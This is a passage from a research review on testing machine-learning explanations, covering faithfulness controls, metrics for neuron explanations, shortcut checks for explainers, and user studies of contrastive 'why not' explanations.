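| Missing fact or unrelated sentence, at an unmentioned answer | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the ruled-out or an unmentioned answer | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
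| Unrelated sentence, at the ruled-out or an unmentioned answer | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The first result for part A is the best evidence that the stated reasons matter. The odds ratio is 3.57 (25 to 7, 95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result remains significant when any one of the three models is left out. But the two edits had the same result in about 92% of cases, so the content of the added sentence seldom made a difference.

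The strongest result is unrelated to the stated reason. In part C, adding the same unrelated sentence to an answer drew the model to that answer more often when the model had ruled it out than when it hadn't mentioned it. A likely explanation is that the ruled-out answer was the runner-up. Before any edit, it had more than twice the probability of the unmentioned answer, so a smaller change could put it ahead. Rastogi found that the effect persisted when the two answers started with similar probabilities, but only nine of those cases were decisive, so the runner-up explanation remains possible.

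Rastogi's conclusion is cautious. The sentences with the missing fact read more naturally than the unrelated ones. In the third of part A cases where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Part B didn't reproduce the effect, though part B may have been too small to detect it. All three models in part B are related to Qwen. The study uses only one English dataset and mostly tests facts about birth, death, parents and film directors.

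The results depended on how they were measured. Rastogi also recorded the probability of the edited answer, which moved in the opposite direction from the models' choices in four of the six comparisons between locations. An early version of the program that read the models' replies counted an answer the model had just rejected as its choice in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked. That error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four.

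Even a large effect would not show why the model originally rejected the answer, because a model that switches after getting the missing fact may have rejected the answer for another reason. The unrelated sentence is still a very good control, and tests of image classifiers need something similar. A test that adds stripes to a picture of a horse to see whether the classifier outputs "zebra" should also try an irrelevant change to the same part of the picture, such as adding a plain blanket.

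### Deliberately damaged explanations

If a scoring method works, making a correct explanation worse should lower its score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies this idea to 18 metrics that compare a concept with a neuron's activity. It takes the best concept for each neuron and damages the concept's labels in two ways. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the "yes" labels to "no", which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of "yes" labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if, in both tests, its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of real neurons and more than 90% of simulated neurons that match their concepts perfectly.

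The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons. Recall here is the share of activating inputs that have the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Metric | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
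| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

The only other metrics that passed were cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Accuracy fails mostly when concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 pictures. A concept that covers only five of them is still 99.95% accurate, and one that covers all ten plus ten others is 99.9% accurate. Both have an IoU of only 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect match. Agreement scores have the same weakness, so F1 or IoU should accompany them when a classifier rarely outputs the label being explained, such as "zebra".

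Whether correlation passes depends on which inputs it is computed on. It fails when half of them come from the inputs that activate the neuron most, as in the scoring of the neuron explanations GPT-4 wrote.

The metrics that pass the tests also did better on neurons with a known function, such as the output unit for a class. Researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how well the scores separated right pairings from wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because no metric can separate concepts that always occur together, like the cars and the letter U in Piratla and colleagues' pictures.

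Another way to damage explanations is to swap them, as *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does with descriptions of internal features in models that control robots. The correct descriptions predicted the features' activity better than shuffled ones in 11 of 12 cases. For one feature, the correct description had an AUROC of 0.97 and shuffled descriptions scored 0.92. The correct description was accurate but not specific to that feature, because several features respond to similar movements. Each case had only 24 video clips, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

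A similar test for an explainer would pair each input with a function that correctly explains the prediction for a different input. If the explainer accepts these mismatched functions as readily as the correct ones, it may have learned only which functions sound reasonable.

### Explanations that fit the evidence

Some evaluations compare explanations with outside evidence instead of the model's behaviour. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to classify texts and explain its answers. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks to measure how much each word counts for or against a class. The table uses logistic regression as the linear classifier and gives the share of its five strongest supporting and opposing words that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned.

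| Dataset | Prediction | Supporting words mentioned | Opposing words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Encyclopedia topics | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News topics | correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News topics | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones on every dataset. This is not evidence that they are less faithful, because according to Patil's detailed description of the method, a word counts as supporting or opposing relative to the class that the linear classifier predicts. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a business story as sport because it contains the word "coach", while the linear classifier correctly labels it business. A faithful explanation would mention "coach", and the word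 could count as opposing.

Patil also removed words from the news stories and ran DeepSeek-R1 again. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without random words and 87.7% without the opposing words. So the opposing words misled the model, but removing the supporting words made little difference. Patil acknowledges that the method measures agreement with an outside standard rather than faithfulness to the language model.

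Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested four models that accept both pictures and text. Each model saw a few labelled pictures and classified a new one, with no explanation or with one of four kinds, ranging from ordinary sentences to description logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with description logic.

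Most of this fall came from Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three models fell by less than one percentage point. This is weak evidence that explaining generally makes classification worse, but it shows that asking for an explanation can change the predictions. Anyone testing a model that explains itself should therefore compare its predictions with and without the explanation.

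Another language model then rated the explanations. Across all four kinds, the rating that correlated most with correct predictions was for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. This is encouraging for contrastive explanations, but the rater was given only the picture and the chosen class, not how the classifier made its choice. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, there may be no visible features that favour "dog", so the explanation will get a low rating even if it accurately reports what caused the error.

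### Three faults and how to detect them

An explainer may learn only which functions in the library usually fail. One way to detect this is to train a second explainer that is given only the candidate functions, without the inputs or the classifier's outputs. If it does almost as well as the first, the labels are predictable from the functions alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns shortcuts of this kind in data used to evaluate automated explanations. The test set should also include classifiers for which "grass" is the right answer.

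Those classifiers can also reveal when an explainer describes the world instead of the classifier. If someone trains a classifier to output "zebra" whenever there is grass, an explainer that accepts "striped AND four-legged" is describing zebras. A related check is to withhold all information about the classifier from the explainer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies this check to language models that describe another model's activations. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could infer from the input text alone.

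The third fault is failure on new inputs. In Tan and colleagues' study, three agents looking for a feature that detects Portuguese chose ones that seemed right on their own test sentences. On new texts, those features didn't respond to an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did respond to English sentences about a warranty. A fair test of an explainer scores it separately on new inputs, new functions and, if it is meant for several classifiers, new classifiers.

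The test also needs enough right functions. With 50 candidates per input, 100 inputs provide 5,000 verdicts but only 100 right functions. If the explainer accepts 90 of them, the margin of error on its recall is about six percentage points.

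## What why-not explanations do for people

An explainer could correctly reject every wrong function and still not help the people who read its rejections. Researchers seldom test whether explanations help users. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual explanation method included any user evaluation. No published study seems to have tested function-level rejections on users, so the evidence has to come from studies of related explanations, mostly ones that compare a system's output with an alternative.

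### When people ask "why not"

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their AI products want to know. Questions about a particular decision came up for every product and often ranked as the most important. Users typically asked them after an output surprised them, which usually means they had expected a different one.

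The designers found that the available tools explained "why" but not "why not". A common tool for text highlights the keywords that contributed to a prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the highlights could make it more confusing, because users couldn't see why those words would lead to the error. A designer of a tool for managing sales stock had a similar problem with LIME, a popular feature-attribution method. LIME could attribute a prediction that an item wouldn't sell to its boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction. She could find out by changing the cut and rerunning the model, which is also how one would test "boot cut" as a candidate function.

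These are designers' reports about users, all from one company. The interviewers also put "why" and "why not" on the same card when they asked about priorities, so the high ranking doesn't show how much of the demand is for "why not".

### Effects on understanding and trust

An early experiment found that people understood a system less well when told why it didn't do something else than when told why it did what it did. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's decisions with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding. The "why" explanations also led to more trust, while participants given "why not" explanations still performed adequately.

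One possible reason is that a "why not" answer can reveal less of the rule. If the rule is that zebras have stripes and four legs, explaining why an animal is a zebra takes both conditions, but "it has no stripes" is enough to explain why a horse isn't one.

Röber and colleagues conducted a study with 236 people, comparing three kinds of explanation with no explanation for a model that predicts house prices from ten features. One group saw feature importance scores. Another saw a point counterfactual, a single changed house that would get a different prediction. A third saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. An interval counterfactual is more like a candidate function than a point counterfactual is, because it covers many houses at once.

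In the first task, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p < 0.05, compared with p = 0.079 for points and p = 0.163 for importance scores). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the study leaves open whether intervals are better than the other two, although the paper concludes that they are.

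The second task is more relevant to why-not explanations, because participants had to predict the model's output for new houses. None of the explanations made a significant difference. People may have used the explanations to interpret individual predictions without learning the model's rule.

In the third task, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but only when participants could see all ten features. With three features hidden, the groups relied on the model about equally.

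Contrast makes explanations shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on its way to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that kitchen coffee ranked above shop coffee. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two: the agent had its own card, and using it ranked above borrowing one.

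Winikoff then tested such answers and found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive ones, trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. That is a good reason not to show users a long list of rejected functions.

### Correcting a likely mistake

The best evidence that a contrast can teach people comes from an experiment on choosing exercises. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked participants to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, based on the person's goals, fitness and preferences. Natalie, for example, is 62, isn't very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

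A one-sided explanation listed the reasons for the AI's suggestion, pilates. A contrastive explanation began by stating that many people would choose resistance training, then compared the two: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To predict what people would choose, the researchers collected 100 unaided answers from 20 people and trained a simple model on them. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, supplied the correct answers and the points on which two exercises differed. GPT-4 turned these points into sentences. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions so that exactly four of the 14 were wrong.

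The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table shows the average score on the last five, adjusted for the score on the first five, and how often participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

| Group | Score afterwards, without help | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
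| No AI | 32% | |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

Participants who saw the predicted choice learned significantly more than those with one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was about a third of the typical spread between individuals (Cohen's d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. Their accuracy while using the AI was 56%, not significantly different from the 58% with one-sided explanations.

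The advantage over a random choice was smaller (d = 0.26) and only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is less certain that predicting the mistake matters. Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was usually a reasonable alternative in this task. Their prediction model was also fairly crude, with 69% accuracy at picking which of two exercises a person had preferred.

The comparison with no AI is less reliable. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI help, which would tend to raise those groups' averages. The comparison between kinds of explanation isn't affected in the same way, because the same rule applied to all of them.

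Contrastive explanations also did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with AI help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions. The alternative in the contrastive explanation was also wrong in these cases, so the comparison did not help participants find the right answer.

Some participants benefited more than others. Among those who saw the predicted choice, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking averaged 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for the rest. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them.

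The main limitation of this result for a why-not explainer is that participants learned about exercise rather than about the AI. Learning about exercise teaches people about the AI only to the extent that the AI is right. The test also came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

### Guessing the unstated foil

Buçinca and colleagues had to predict a foil because people rarely state one. For one group, they instead got the exact foil by having participants make a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. These participants learned no more than those who saw a predicted foil, and they felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI. Asking "which class did you expect?" only after a user has questioned an output would be less of an imposition, though the experiment didn't test that.

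A system that doesn't ask for the foil has to infer it. In an experiment with 15 short scenarios, Besch and Gerstenberg showed that people do this mainly by judging what could have happened instead. Their explanation is that learning what happened changes which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the scenario about Sally's window, Frank is the one who wants cooler air, and air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader would naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

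The four language models in the study did not show the same pattern as people. The table shows how often each model's most common foil matched people's. It also shows, for people and for each model, how much of the variation in foil choices could be predicted from their own judgments of what could have happened instead.

| | Matched the most common human choice | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
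| People | | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

Each scenario had three options, so guessing would match about five times in 15. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than that. Even the two larger models often picked a foil that conflicted with their own answers about what could have happened. Newer models may do better, but the task was also easier than a real conversation, where nobody supplies a list of three foils.

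A simpler method is to use the classifier's second most likely class as the foil. In the exercise task, Buçinca and colleagues compared the predicted human choice with the expert model's second choice, and the two agreed only 63% of the time. So a system that always used the second choice would often contrast the prediction with an alternative people didn't have in mind.

If the user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff avoids guessing by including every reason that would appear in the answer for at least one valid foil. This is safe but loses some of the brevity that makes contrast useful, and with hundreds of classes the answer could become very long.

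### Choosing which rejections to show

Function-level explanations have the same problem on a larger scale. If the library has 50 candidates and one is right, the explainer has 49 rejections to report. Almost all of them would waste the user's time, because nobody thought those functions explained the prediction. The system should show only the few rejections of functions that the user was likely to believe.

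*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) suggests what happens when a system ignores what users have in mind. In the study, 750 healthy people watched a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. One kind had a fixed foil: "If your scalp and jaw didn't hurt, I'd have suggested you had a Migraine."

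The kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust for either disease (p = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis). Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious. Ruling out migraine doesn't help someone who is worried about a stroke. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that a symptom checker needs to show that it has considered the diseases the user knows about. The comments make this plausible, but the researchers didn't test an explanation that shows this.

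Researchers could adapt the method of Buçinca and colleagues to find out which functions users believe the classifier follows. They would show people some of the classifier's inputs and outputs, ask them what rule it follows, and count the answers. If 40 of 100 people said "striped" and two said "grass", rejecting "striped" would correct 38 more people than rejecting "grass". "Striped" is also the hard negative in the zebra example, but a hard negative won't always be a common answer, because a function could agree with the classifier on almost every input and still be too strange for anyone to think of.

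When the most popular guess is right, there is no common mistake to correct. The exercise system showed a wrong alternative anyway. On 50 test characters, the model of human choices agreed with the expert model 60% of the time, and in those cases the system presented the second-ranked human choice as what many people would choose. An explainer should instead confirm the popular function and leave out the rejection, since inventing a misconception would mislead the user about what other people think.

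Showing people a wrong function could also make them more likely to believe it. When participants in the exercise study didn't follow the AI, they picked the alternative more often if the explanation had mentioned it, at similar rates whether the alternative was a predicted human choice or a random one. A why-not explanation should therefore include an input that proves the function wrong. "The classifier doesn't output 'zebra' for this striped snake, so it isn't just detecting stripes" gives the user a reason to drop the idea, which "not stripes" alone doesn't.

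An experiment could test this directly by showing three groups the accepted function, "striped and four-legged". The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see a popular wrong function with its counterexample, and the third would also see a randomly chosen wrong function with its counterexample. Everyone would then predict the classifier's output for new pictures, including striped animals without four legs. If the effect were as large as the 0.35 in the exercise study, each group would need about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.
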